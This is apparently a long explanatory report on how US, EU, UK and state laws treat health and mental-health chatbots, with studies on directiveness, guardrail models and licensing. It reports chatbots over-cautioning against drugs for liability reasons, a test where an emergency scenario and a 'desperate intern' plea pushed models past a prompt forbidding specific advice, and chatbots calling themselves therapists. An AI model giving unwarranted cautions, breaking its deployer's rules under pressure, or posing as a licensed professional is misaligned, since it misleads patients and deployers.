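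FDA loosened its policy on this software in January 2026, but only for advice to professionals. Previously, FDA would regulate software as a device if it recommended a single course of action instead of a set of options. FDA still considers such software a device but no longer intends to enforce the requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic for a provider to consider. Makary's remark about ChatGPT came in the same week as this guidance, so some people may have thought FDA had exempted consumer chatbots too.

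A chatbot that does not qualify for this exclusion is not necessarily a device. Its maker can still argue that it has no medical purpose, or rely on the wellness exclusion or FDA's enforcement discretion. As written, the law is stricter with software that advises patients than with software that advises doctors, but FDA has not applied it to consumer chatbots.

### What FDA asked its advisers in November 2025

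FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, which advises FDA but does not make its decisions, met on November 6, 2025, to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would concern only devices whose makers intend them to diagnose, treat or prevent mental health conditions, and would not focus on broadly available AI tools. The most widely used chatbots were therefore outside its scope.

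By then FDA had authorized fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, none of which used AI. Most require a prescription, and each targets a specific condition, such as insomnia or an anxiety disorder. FDA asked whether a chatbot therapist would be intended for one condition or several, because the answer determines what evidence its maker needs. A chatbot that answers anything fits this system poorly, since nobody can run a trial for every condition a user might mention.

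FDA asked the committee to consider a hypothetical patient with major depression who is often tearful because of growing stress. The patient refuses to see a therapist but is willing to try software, so a clinician prescribes a device built on a large language model that imitates conversation with a therapist. FDA asked about the device's benefits and risks, the safeguards it would need and the evidence its maker should provide.

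It then changed the scenario in four steps. The maker first sells the device without a prescription, then has it diagnose and treat people who have never seen a clinician about their symptoms, then extends it to several conditions related to sadness, and finally offers it to children and adolescents. By the third step, people would be using the imaginary product much as they already use general chatbots, except that its maker openly calls it treatment.

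FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that committee members saw a benefit in earlier and wider access to therapy, especially in rural areas. But they wanted a clinician to examine each patient before prescribing the device, partly because substance use or a metabolic condition can cause psychiatric symptoms. They also wanted patients to have a plan in case their symptoms got worse, and they suggested a one-tap button for reaching further help.

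The members were more comfortable with software that treats mild symptoms than with software for moderate to severe depression. They suggested that trials of a device that works without a clinician may need to show that it performs as well as one with human involvement. They also wanted such a device to have some way to confirm that the user has a diagnosed depressive disorder. A general chatbot can ask about a diagnosis but normally can't verify the answer.

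Members also warned against a device's function shifting away from its intended use. They saw a need to separate wellness from medical care, particularly for children, to avoid "scope creep".

Several members of the public questioned whether wellness and medical use can be separated. Diana Zuckerman, president of the nonprofit National Center for Health Research, argued that the categories overlap and that vulnerable users may move quickly from mild problems to crises. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, whose app Ash helps users with stress and relationship problems, argued that existing FDA policy already deals with the main risks of wellness products. When Dr. Torous asked how Slingshot separates the two uses, Hull pointed to repeated notices that the app cannot diagnose and that users must combine it with professional care.

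Hull's answer addresses intended use better than it addresses Zuckerman's concern. The notices are evidence of what Slingshot built the app to do, but a user who came to talk about work stress can still mention that they haven't slept for four nights and feel wonderful, which are possible signs of mania.

### What FDA has authorized since

A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that by the autumn of 2026 FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none with generative AI. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reported that on June 25, 2026, a company called UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what it calls the first software as a medical device to use patient-facing large language models. That announcement appears to contradict the spokesperson's statement.

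FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc describes prescription software for adults with type 2 diabetes, a much narrower product than a health chatbot. A clinician sets the type of insulin, the dose limits and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the software calculates the next instruction from the clinician's rules. FDA compared it with an existing insulin product, d-Nav, and found the two substantially equivalent, which is the standard for 510(k) clearance. UpDoc submitted usability studies and software documentation but no clinical study.

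The summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but never a language model. It also requires the dosing logic to remain deterministic, so the same readings under the same plan always produce the same dose. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, explains that the language model handles the conversation while a locked algorithm handles the dosing.

*First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearances, dates this clearance to December 23, 2025. On the day of UpDoc's announcement, Innolitics could not tell whether the company meant that clearance or a newer one. If UpDoc meant the December clearance, the company and the health department may be counting differently because the department looks at the dosing function and UpDoc looks at the conversation around it. Either way, the clearance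 is a poor precedent for a chatbot that answers anything, because FDA reviewed an insulin calculator that follows a doctor's rules.

FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) describes a pilot program, TEMPO, that lets companies offer certain digital devices to patients in a Medicare payment program for chronic disease. The pilot does not authorize the devices, but FDA does not intend to enforce requirements such as premarket authorization for that use. In return, the companies must collect and report data on how the devices perform. FDA states that it has not yet evaluated whether they are effective.

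That page, from July 2026, names only Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors. By August 21 three more companies had joined, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. One of them, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioral therapy through an AI voice agent to Medicare patients with significant depression or anxiety. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* describes 20-minute telephone sessions. Clinicians review the content, receive real-time safety alerts and can take over. Limbic is therefore delivering what FDA's advisers discussed in November, with a clinician responsible for each patient, before FDA has reviewed whether it works.

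Dexcom's two AI products show how much regulation depends on a product's stated purpose. In 2024 the company added generative AI to its over-the-counter sensors to give personalized wellness recommendations, and said the feature needed no FDA submission. The Dexcom program in TEMPO also gives users tailored guidance based on their glucose data, but its stated uses include helping to screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes. Screening for a disease is a medical device purpose, so Dexcom needed FDA's enforcement discretion to offer the program without authorization.

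FDA says it is preparing guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices. Its 2026 discussion paper on generative AI drew hundreds of comments, Reuter reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). The discussion paper leaves open when a general chatbot becomes a device.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation gives the maker's stated purpose even more weight than US law does. Software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. Regulators look for that purpose in the label, the instructions and the promotional material. The regulation's preamble excludes software for lifestyle and well-being, and also general-purpose software, even when people use it in a health care setting. A maker's knowledge of how the public uses its product has no comparable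 role, so OpenAI's counts of health questions would matter less under EU law than under US law.

The EU Court of Justice developed this approach in two cases. *Brain Products* (2012) concerned a system that recorded electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. A competitor wanted it off the market because it lacked certification as a medical device, but the manufacturer said it was not for medical use. The court ruled that a product that measures a bodily process is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. By that reasoning, a sleep tracker intended to satisfy curiosity or help with athletic training is not a medical device.

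*Snitem* (2017) concerned software that helped doctors prescribe drugs by checking a patient's data for contraindications, harmful interactions and excessive doses. The court held that such a function is a medical device even though the software never acts on the body. This makes it harder for a chatbot company to argue that its product isn't a medical device because it only produces text. If the company intends a feature to check a user's sleeping pills against their other medicines, that feature is probably a medical device, whatever the rest of the chatbot does.

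This approach is weak because the manufacturer largely controls the evidence. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik argue that companies can avoid the regulation through disclaimers and careful product descriptions, so that two tools with similar functions face different obligations. The EU's AI Act generally treats AI in medical devices as high-risk and adds duties on matters such as risk management and bias. A chatbot that avoids the device rules also avoids those duties, and the remaining rules for general-purpose AI do not require proof that its health advice is sound.

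Disclaimers don't always keep a chatbot from being classed as a medical device. Freyer and colleagues considered AI Doctor a device under EU rules despite its disclaimer, because its developer presented it as a medical specialist. A disclaimer is more effective when the rest of the marketing is consistent with it, which gives companies with careful lawyers an advantage, even over those with safer products.

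van Kolfschooten and Petročnik propose reversing the presumption. Software that processes clinical-grade health data and gives personalized health guidance would count as medical unless its maker showed otherwise. That would probably cover ChatGPT Health with a user's records connected, but it might miss the user who simply types that their partner hears them stop breathing, because that conversation contains no clinical data. When the health space launched in January 2026, OpenAI excluded users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik infer that the company expected regulatory friction there, though OpenAI's announcement gives no reason.

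British law also depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose. In guidance published in February 2025, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, the UK device regulator, asks makers of digital mental health technology to consider both what their product is for and how much its software does. A static page of relaxation tips is therefore unlikely to be a device, while an AI program that delivers therapy for an anxiety disorder probably is. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company Limbic made the first mental health AI product to gain UK certification as a Class IIa device, a medium-risk category that requires assessment by an outside body. In Britain, Limbic offers guided therapy exercises and conversational support on demand.

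## General information and individualized advice

Device law classifies a product by its intended purpose, in Europe even more than in the United States. Users see only a chatbot's replies, which may not match that purpose. A chatbot intended for wellness can still tell someone to change a prescription, and many of the replies from one that FDA would regulate may be harmless facts. The replies therefore need a scale that doesn't depend on the product's legal status.

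General information is a statement that would suit any reader equally well, like an encyclopedia entry on caffeine. Individualized medical advice is a diagnosis, treatment or care recommendation fitted to one person's facts. Google researchers needed a more exact definition, because they were building a medical chatbot that had to avoid giving such advice. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, count a reply as individualized medical advice if it does either of two things:

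- It gives a specific diagnosis, based on an interpretation of the patient's symptoms, medical history or test results.
- It suggests a treatment plan, medication, lifestyle change, test, referral or other intervention tailored to the patient's needs and health goals.

Treatment direction is a narrower term, for telling someone to start, stop or change a treatment.

The Google definition is broader than most people would expect because it includes lifestyle changes. If a user says that their shift starts at eight and the chatbot suggests getting up at 6:30 every day, it has tailored a lifestyle change to that user, which the definition counts as individualized medical advice. The same suggestion is ordinary sleep management under FDA's wellness policy. Vedadi and colleagues could use a broad definition because a doctor would later give each patient any advice the chatbot had withheld.

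### Six answers to one sleep problem

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they wake at three most nights, drink two glasses of wine at ten and take a prescription sleeping pill. The chatbot could give any of these answers:

1. "Alcohol can disturb sleep."
2. "People who drink in the evening often sleep better if they stop a few hours before bed."
3. "Try a week without the wine and see whether you still wake at three."
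4. "It sounds like you have insomnia, and the wine is making it worse."
5. "Ask your doctor whether you should still be taking that pill."
6. "Stop your sleeping pill tonight."

The statement that alcohol can disturb sleep is general information. So is the remark about people who drink in the evening, although it hints at something to do. The suggestion of a week without wine uses the user's own facts, so it counts as individualized advice under the Google definition, even though a friend might say the same thing. "It sounds like you have insomnia" is a hedged diagnosis. Suggesting that the user ask a doctor about the pill is a referral, and telling the user to stop taking it is treatment direction.

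Answers along this list vary in how closely they fit the user's facts and in directiveness, meaning how strongly they push the user toward a particular action. These two properties tend to rise together, but one can be high while the other is low. The diagnosis fits the user closely but recommends no action, whereas "Never take a sleeping pill with alcohol" is highly directive but would suit any reader.

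That general warning is also the most important thing the chatbot could tell this user, since alcohol and many sleeping pills both slow breathing. If the chatbot says only that alcohol can disturb sleep, it keeps to general information but misses the danger. Keeping to general statements limits what a chatbot can get wrong about a person, but it doesn't make the answer adequate.

### FDA's two axes

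FDA's discussion paper of August 18, 2026, builds directiveness into a framework for judging risk. The framework has two axes, which Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) sets out with FDA's own examples. The first is what the software function does, in four steps:

1. It gives non-directive information, such as a score for someone's cardiovascular risk.
2. It gives action-directing information, such as a pointed push to seek emergency care.
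3. It takes action under a clinician's supervision.
4. It takes action on its own.

The second axis is the consequence of relying on an incorrect output, from limited to severe. Risk rises along both axes, so a function that acts alone in a matter of life and death has the highest risk.

Some of FDA's examples differ mainly in their consequences. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the second axis, because a mistake would probably leave the user with some itching. Advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain ranks high, as does advice on adjusting basal insulin, the long-acting background dose that many people with diabetes take. In all three cases, the software only supplies information. Among functions that act on their own, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection carries less risk than ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a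 stroke.

All six sleep answers are information, so they belong in the first two steps of the activity axis, but they differ greatly in how much harm they could do. "Alcohol can disturb sleep" is non-directive and would do little harm if it were wrong. "Try a week without the wine" directs an action, but the likely harm from an error is small for someone who drinks two glasses a night. "Stop your sleeping pill tonight" also directs an action, and it could cause severe harm because people who have taken certain sleeping pills for months can have seizures if they stop suddenly. The harm also depends on facts the user may have left out. If the user actually drinks two bottles a night, a week without wine could cause dangerous withdrawal.

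FDA treats directiveness as a continuum. According to the law firm Hall Render's summary, *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an answer can be more directive when it is more closely tailored to the user or points more clearly to an action, even without words like "recommend" or "should." For example, a chatbot could tell a user that many people with their symptoms have suddenly stopped taking this pill without any trouble. A tired user could easily act on that statement even though it doesn't recommend anything.

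Innolitics also reports that, in FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an output that directs action less directive. Hall Render reports only that the phrase *may* not have that effect. Innolitics's version seems right in most cases. Suppose a chatbot writes at eleven at night, "Stop your sleeping pill tonight, and talk to your doctor." A user who follows this will skip the pill before any doctor's office opens. But if the chatbot writes, "Ask your doctor whether you should still be taking that pill," the recommended action is the conversation with the doctor, and the decision about the pill comes after it.

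FDA is also considering whether software for patients carries more risk than software for professionals, because patients are less able to tell whether an output is reliable. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) connects this with the exclusion for clinical decision support, which also depends on whether the user can review a recommendation independently. FDA would evaluate chatbots on whole, realistic conversations, because a conversation that starts with general information can become directive over many turns. It would count too much caution as an error as well as too little, so a chatbot that sent everyone who sleeps poorly to the emergency department would score badly.

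### What the framework leaves open

The framework applies only to functions that are already medical devices, so even a highly directive reply can fall outside it. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA does not match regions of the grid to particular amounts of testing or to the three existing device risk classes.

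The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, agrees in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a disclaimer does not make an output less directive. But it objects that companies also need to know what does. It says they need positive criteria and worked examples, without which two makers may describe similar products differently. The Chamber also warns that sharp boundaries between categories would encourage companies to design products around the boundaries instead of the risk. That concern is reasonable because the wellness policy already depends heavily on two set phrases.

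The Chamber is less persuasive about patients. It argues that software for patients should not count as riskier merely because a patient reads the output. It contrasts a tool that collects information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The contrast is fair, but the first tool is safer mainly because a clinician will see the information before anyone acts on it. Some people use chatbots because they have no appointment to wait for, so no clinician reviews the output before they act on it.

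All of this is provisional. FDA describes the document as for discussion only, not as draft or final guidance, and does not address whether current law would allow the approaches it discusses. RAPS's *GenAI*, a news report from a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years, because FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices led to an action plan in 2021 and to the main guidance documents only years later.

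### Telling a model not to give advice

A developer who wants a model to give only general information might instruct it to do so. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested how well such an instruction works. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 as they were in May 2024. Their preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024), describes the experiment in detail.

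Every conversation began with the same prompt, which described the model as a decision support tool in a doctor's office that FDA had not authorized. For that reason, the model could only provide information meant to support a health professional, and its advice could not replace or direct that professional's judgment. The prompt also stated that a specific diagnostic or treatment output would break these rules, especially in a time-critical illness.

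The model then received three requests. The first concerned preventive care for an imaginary patient. The second described one of five emergencies: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), stroke or opioid overdose. The third was a plea from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do. The researchers ran each scenario five times, giving 25 responses per model for each request. They counted a response as device-like if it provided a specific diagnosis or treatment recommendation.

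| Request | GPT-4, device-like responses | Llama 3, device-like responses |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Plea from an intern | 80% | 36% |

The zero for Llama 3 excludes four preventive care responses, three of them about psychiatry, in which the model began to show device-like text and then replaced it with a refusal. The plea, which the researchers meant to break the model's rules, produced lower rates than the emergency alone, possibly because the models had often answered the question already.

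These rates show that the instruction failed, but they are a poor measure of danger because the right answer in an emergency often breaks the prompt's rules. For example, a model that told a bystander to give naloxone, the antidote to opioids, broke those rules but may have given the best available advice. Weissman and colleagues recognize this and note that the FDA has no category for decision support aimed at bystanders.

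The paper also reports that all the models' suggestions were clinically appropriate. This is hard to accept, because the paper's own table lists aspirin as Llama 3's recommendation for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin doesn't treat anaphylaxis or an overdose, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

The experiment is also limited as evidence about sleep chatbots because the imaginary user was a professional, the scenarios were emergencies, and each cell had only 25 responses. Both models are more than two years old, so the percentages are weak evidence about the models people use in late 2026. But Vedadi and colleagues, who worked with Google's later Gemini 2.0 Flash, also concluded that instructions alone were not enough, since worried patients ask for a diagnosis and a model tuned to be helpful may give one.

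### A second model that checks the first

A guarded version of AMIE, Google's research chatbot for diagnostic conversations, uses another model to check every reply. The system interviews the patient, then writes a clinical note and a draft message containing a diagnosis and a plan. A primary care doctor reviews both, edits them if necessary, and either authorizes the message or arranges a follow-up. The patient receives no individualized advice until the doctor has approved it.

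During the interview, a dialogue agent drafts each reply from the conversation so far, a running summary of the patient's history and instructions for the current stage. Partway through, it lists likely diagnoses and uses them to choose its next questions, but does not reveal them. A guardrail agent screens each draft for individualized advice and revises any reply that contains it, making at most three attempts per turn to limit the patient's wait.

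The guardrail agent is itself a language model, with a prompt that contains the two-part definition and many examples. The researchers tuned the prompt on conversations from an earlier AMIE study in which medical students had labeled the medical advice. Presumably they adjusted it until the agent's classifications better matched the students' labels.

To test the system, the researchers wrote scenarios for 60 imaginary patients. Actors played each patient three times, once with the guarded AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice. The researchers told the actors to raise concerns and ask questions, including about their diagnosis, which made the rule harder to follow. Independent physicians then read the conversations and marked any advice.

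The guarded AMIE avoided individualized advice in 90.0% of its consultations (54 of 60), compared with 91.7% (55 of 60) for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 71.7% (43 of 60) for the doctors. With so few consultations, AMIE's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 95%. The doctors' lower rate is understandable, since they normally give patients a diagnosis. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study does not replicate existing practice and probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

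AMIE collected useful information even while holding back advice. Its leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios according to an automated rating, compared with 53.3% for the doctors and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Reviewing its work took a doctor about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. But the reviewing doctors judged that about 40% of the sections they read needed edits likely to matter clinically, and one common edit was to add an escalation.

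The design is hard to transfer to a consumer chatbot because the guardrail postpones advice until a professional can give it, and most wellness apps have no professional to do so. The definition also includes tests and referrals, so a guardrail that applied it strictly would remove "Ask your doctor about a sleep test" from a reply to a user who says their partner hears their breathing stop. The reviewing doctor in Google's system would give that advice later, but nobody would in a sleep app. A developer who borrowed the guardrail would therefore need to make an exception for advice to seek care.

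### How a chatbot's cautions changed medical care

A chatbot can influence treatment without prescribing or ordering anything. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long experiment that measured this influence across more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. The researchers randomly divided the doctors into two groups. In one group, a random half of the patients who booked received access to a chatbot before the visit. Patients of the other doctors received no access, so the researchers could check whether doctors in the first group changed how they treated all their patients, including those without the chatbot.

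The chatbot invited patients to describe their symptoms and gave them personalized guidance. It attached cautions, such as warnings about side effects or the risks of self-medication, to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine. It recommended antibiotics without a caution in only 7.8% of mentions, compared with 94.5% for diagnostic tests.

The patients' care shifted in the same direction. Access to the chatbot lowered the share of patients who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share of visits that included a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of the patients who were offered the chatbot used it, so the effect on users must have been larger. Assuming the offer made no difference to anyone who ignored it, Chen and colleagues estimate that prescriptions fell by 27 points and testing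 rose by 16 points among users. Total spending did not change.

This is the best evidence here that advice can be directive without containing commands. The chatbot only provided information, as classified on FDA's activity axis, but its warnings about drugs discouraged their use. However, the researchers randomized access to the chatbot, not the wording of its replies. Patients who used it may also have described their symptoms better or thought harder about what they wanted from the visit. Because the change in care matched the chatbot's advice, its cautions were probably a cause, but they may not have been the only one.

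The effects occurred mostly with doctors who said they were open to patients' input, and were largely absent with those who stressed their own authority. Doctors did not start treating their other patients differently. Over the following months, the fall in prescriptions faded among the patients who had been offered the chatbot, but the rise in testing persisted at 1.6 points.

It is unclear whether patients were better off. Those with access were slightly less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, but that estimate is only marginally significant and could reflect where they sought care. In smaller, less precise surveys, they reported being less satisfied with their visits and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice. Doctors found that these patients described their symptoms more clearly. A patient who arrives with a chatbot's warnings about sleeping pills might avoid a drug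 they don't need, or refuse one that would help.

### Developers' rules and disclaimers

Chen and colleagues attribute the chatbot's caution to developers' fear of liability. They argue that a company could be sued if its model recommends a drug that harms someone, while patients and the health system pay for unnecessary tests. As evidence, they cite the April 2025 version of OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, which lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its objectives.

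Liability is a plausible motive, but its influence is hard to separate from that of ordinary medical opinion. Doctors warn against taking antibiotics without good reason, so a model trained on medical writing would probably do the same even if its developer didn't fear lawsuits. The near absence of cautions about tests fits the liability explanation better, because medical writing also contains many warnings about needless testing.

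Under the 2025 guidelines, OpenAI's models were to provide medical information but not definitive advice, and to include disclaimers directing users to licensed professionals. The rule on mental health was stricter and barred the models from providing diagnoses or recommending specific treatments or medications. Anthropic has similarly said that it designs Claude to include disclaimers suited to the context, acknowledge uncertainty and direct users to health professionals for personalized guidance.

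Because of the word "definitive," a model could say "It sounds like you have insomnia" and arguably comply with OpenAI's general medical rule, although the statement would count as a diagnosis under Google's definition. Hedging can satisfy OpenAI's rule because it restricts how certain the model may sound, but it makes no difference under Google's rule, which restricts what the model may talk about.

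Compliance with the rules on disclaimers also varies. Chen and colleagues cite two audits (Reis et al., 2026; Sharma et al., 2025) as evidence that disclaimers and referral advice become more common as questions become more urgent, differ between developers, and change in form over time. The increase with urgency makes sense, because people learn to ignore warnings that appear under every answer to a routine question, such as one about bedtimes. The differences between developers are harder to defend. Two people who describe the same symptom to different chatbots may get different ideas of how serious it is. If a chatbot has changed since last year, its users also can't safely treat a missing disclaimer as reassurance.

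If FDA is right about directiveness, losing a disclaimer matters less than it seems when a chatbot tells the user to do something risky. "Stop your sleeping pill tonight" is dangerous with or without a line about doctors. A disclaimer can do more good after general information, where it may prompt someone to mention a fact that changes the answer. But telling users to treat a chatbot as a reference book does not ensure that they will. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a literature review, notes that people increasingly use general-purpose models for health decisions despite statements that the models are not for clinical decision-making.

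Sleep problems also show why it is awkward to have a stricter rule for mental health than for physical health. Psychiatrists classify insomnia as a mental disorder, while sleep apnea is a disorder of breathing. Both can leave a person exhausted after a full night in bed. A model that followed OpenAI's 2025 guidelines would have to guess which of the two a user had before determining how much it could say.

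## Licensing laws and the words a chatbot may use about itself

Professional licensing law governs who may diagnose, treat or offer therapy, and who may use titles such as "doctor" or "psychologist". FDA applies device law nationwide according to a product's intended use, while each state writes and enforces its own licensing laws. A company can comply with one and break the other. An app that promises only to help users manage stress isn't a device, but it may break a state title law if it introduces itself as a psychologist. Limbic's AI voice agent delivers therapy under an FDA pilot with clinicians supervising, but Illinois forbids licensed therapists from letting AI talk with clients that way.

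### Four state laws from 2025

Illinois has the broadest ban of the four. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars any person or company from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy as services "to diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioral health. The word "improve" is difficult to apply because almost any stress app is meant to improve its users' mental health.

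The act exempts religious counseling and peer support, as well as publicly available self-help and educational material that is not presented as offering therapy. The state's professional regulator can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling or record-keeping, but may not let it detect emotions, make independent therapeutic decisions or engage in "therapeutic communication" with clients. That term includes offering empathy to someone in distress, but it appears only in the limits on professionals and covers only clinical or professional settings, so the act does not outlaw a chatbot merely for being sympathetic.

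The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) prohibits anyone who operates or provides an AI system from stating or implying that the system can deliver professional mental health care, or that it is a therapist, counselor, psychiatrist or doctor. They also may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. Nevada defines that care as diagnosing, treating or preventing mental illnesses or emotional or behavioral disorders, which is narrower than improving someone's mental health. Self-help products are exempt if they do not purport to provide professional care. The maximum penalty is $15,000 per violation. The law also bars licensed providers from using AI in direct care, though they may use it for administrative tasks.

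Utah permits therapy chatbots and regulates the companies that supply them. Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) classifies a tool as a mental health chatbot if it uses generative AI to hold conversations like those a person would have in confidence with a therapist, and if its supplier represents, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can provide therapy or help someone manage or treat a mental health condition. The definition excludes tools that offer only scripted output, such as guided meditations, and tools that only connect users with human therapists.

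The supplier must disclose that the chatbot is AI before first use, after a week's absence and whenever a user asks. It may not sell users' messages, and it may share their health information only in limited circumstances. Fines run up to $2,500 per violation, or $5,000 for violating an order.

Utah also gives suppliers a defense against claims of unlicensed practice if they document how they built the chatbot and file and follow a written safety policy. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) require that policy to describe how licensed therapists take part in development, how the supplier responds to acute danger, and how it tests the chatbot to ensure that its output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed human. That last standard is demanding because a supplier would first have to estimate the risks of human therapy.

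California regulates the words used to describe a chatbot rather than the service it provides. State law already prohibited unlicensed people from using certain professional titles. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) lets licensing boards enforce those prohibitions against companies that develop or deploy AI with such titles in its advertising or functionality. It also bans terms implying that a licensed human is providing the AI's advice. The law covers doctors and nurses as well as therapists, and it has no self-help exemption. It sets no fixed fine, but each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, and boards can seek injunctions.

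The California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory* treats these violations as unlicensed practice and says possible responses include cease-and-desist letters and citations. It says the ban covers "clinical terminology" that could make people think the AI is a licensed professional, though the statute doesn't use that phrase. A chatbot that explains what sleep apnea is should therefore be safe if it doesn't imply that a licensed person is speaking.

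### Laws enacted in 2026

Five more states followed in 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). Vermont has barred AI from independently delivering mental health services since June 17. Maine's law, in effect since July 29, treats offering AI therapy without a licensed professional as an unfair trade practice. Colorado's ban on AI therapy chatbots and its limits on how licensed therapists use AI took effect on August 12. Rhode Island's law resembles the Illinois act and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

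Tennessee's narrower law, which took effect on July 1, bans developers and deployers from advertising or representing an AI system as a qualified mental health professional. According to the website Dear Hueman, each violation carries a penalty of up to $5,000, and individuals have a right to sue.

### One stress conversation under four laws

Suppose a user tells a general-purpose chatbot that stress about work is keeping them awake. The chatbot teaches them to breathe slowly. The user then writes that one mistake in a report will get them fired. The chatbot asks what evidence supports that prediction and helps them write a more balanced one. This is a technique from cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), in which people examine and test the thoughts that make their distress worse. The chatbot then says, "As your therapist, I think you handled that well," although no licensed professional is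 involved.

| Step | Illinois | Nevada | Utah | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches breathing | Probably exempt as self-help | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Works through thoughts | Doubtful | Probably allowed for a general chatbot | Allowed, perhaps with duties to disclose and protect data | Allowed |
| Calls itself a therapist | Probably a violation | A violation if the company knowingly caused it | Not banned by the 2025 law, but other licensing rules may apply | Possibly a violation |

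These results are inferences from the wording of the four 2025 laws. The breathing exercise is the easiest step because it resembles a page in a self-help book. Utah's exclusion for scripted exercises wouldn't cover this chatbot because it also composes its own replies. But the law would impose duties only if the user could reasonably expect help with a mental health condition.

The CBT exercise is harder to classify. MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*, a review of state legislation, notes that wellness apps often include stress management and CBT exercises, and that many mental health services can cross into licensed services. Under Illinois law, a chatbot that questions a user's fears about being fired appears to be providing a service to improve mental health. The company's best argument would be that the chatbot is a self-help resource, which is plausible for a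 fixed worksheet but less so for a conversation that adapts to every answer.

In Nevada, a therapy exercise carries less legal risk if a chatbot improvises it, because nobody specifically programmed the chatbot to provide therapy. An app built to deliver cognitive behavioral therapy for anxiety disorders would face more risk, even if its exercises were better.

A chatbot that calls itself a therapist weakens its company's position in Illinois, because the self-help exemption covers only resources that don't purport to offer therapy. Nevada's law covers what a company says itself and what it *knowingly* causes or programs its system to say, so a company might escape liability the first time its model unexpectedly claims to be a therapist. That defense would weaken once users had reported the problem. In California, whether the claim is a violation depends on whether the older licensing laws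 protect the word "therapist" on its own and whether the user would think a licensed human was replying. "I'm a licensed psychologist" would be a much clearer violation.

A statement such as "I'm an AI and this isn't therapy" is therefore more useful under licensing law than under device law, where the FDA gave little weight to WHOOP's disclaimers. It can help keep a product within the self-help exemptions in Illinois and Nevada, but it would not protect a Nevada company that had specifically programmed its chatbot to treat anxiety disorders.

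### How often chatbots use professional titles

*Generative AI's healthcare professional role creep* (Chu, Modi and colleagues, 2025) counted professional titles in OpenAI's GPT store, where people publish customized versions of ChatGPT. From September 2 to 6, 2024, the team searched for 21 terms, including "doctor", "therapist", "mental health" and "cardiology". They included GPTs that appeared to help or inform patients or health professionals, and excluded those described as solely for academic research. Two researchers independently reviewed each name and description and grouped the GPTs by audience and specialty. The team also recorded whether a professional title appeared.

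The search found 1,055 GPTs, of which 587 concerned psychology. Professional titles appeared in 624 of the 1,055 (59%). The most common were "therapist" (170 GPTs), "psychologist" (139) and "doctor" (104). None of the 1,055 appeared on the lists of approved AI devices that the team checked for the United States, the European Union and Australia.

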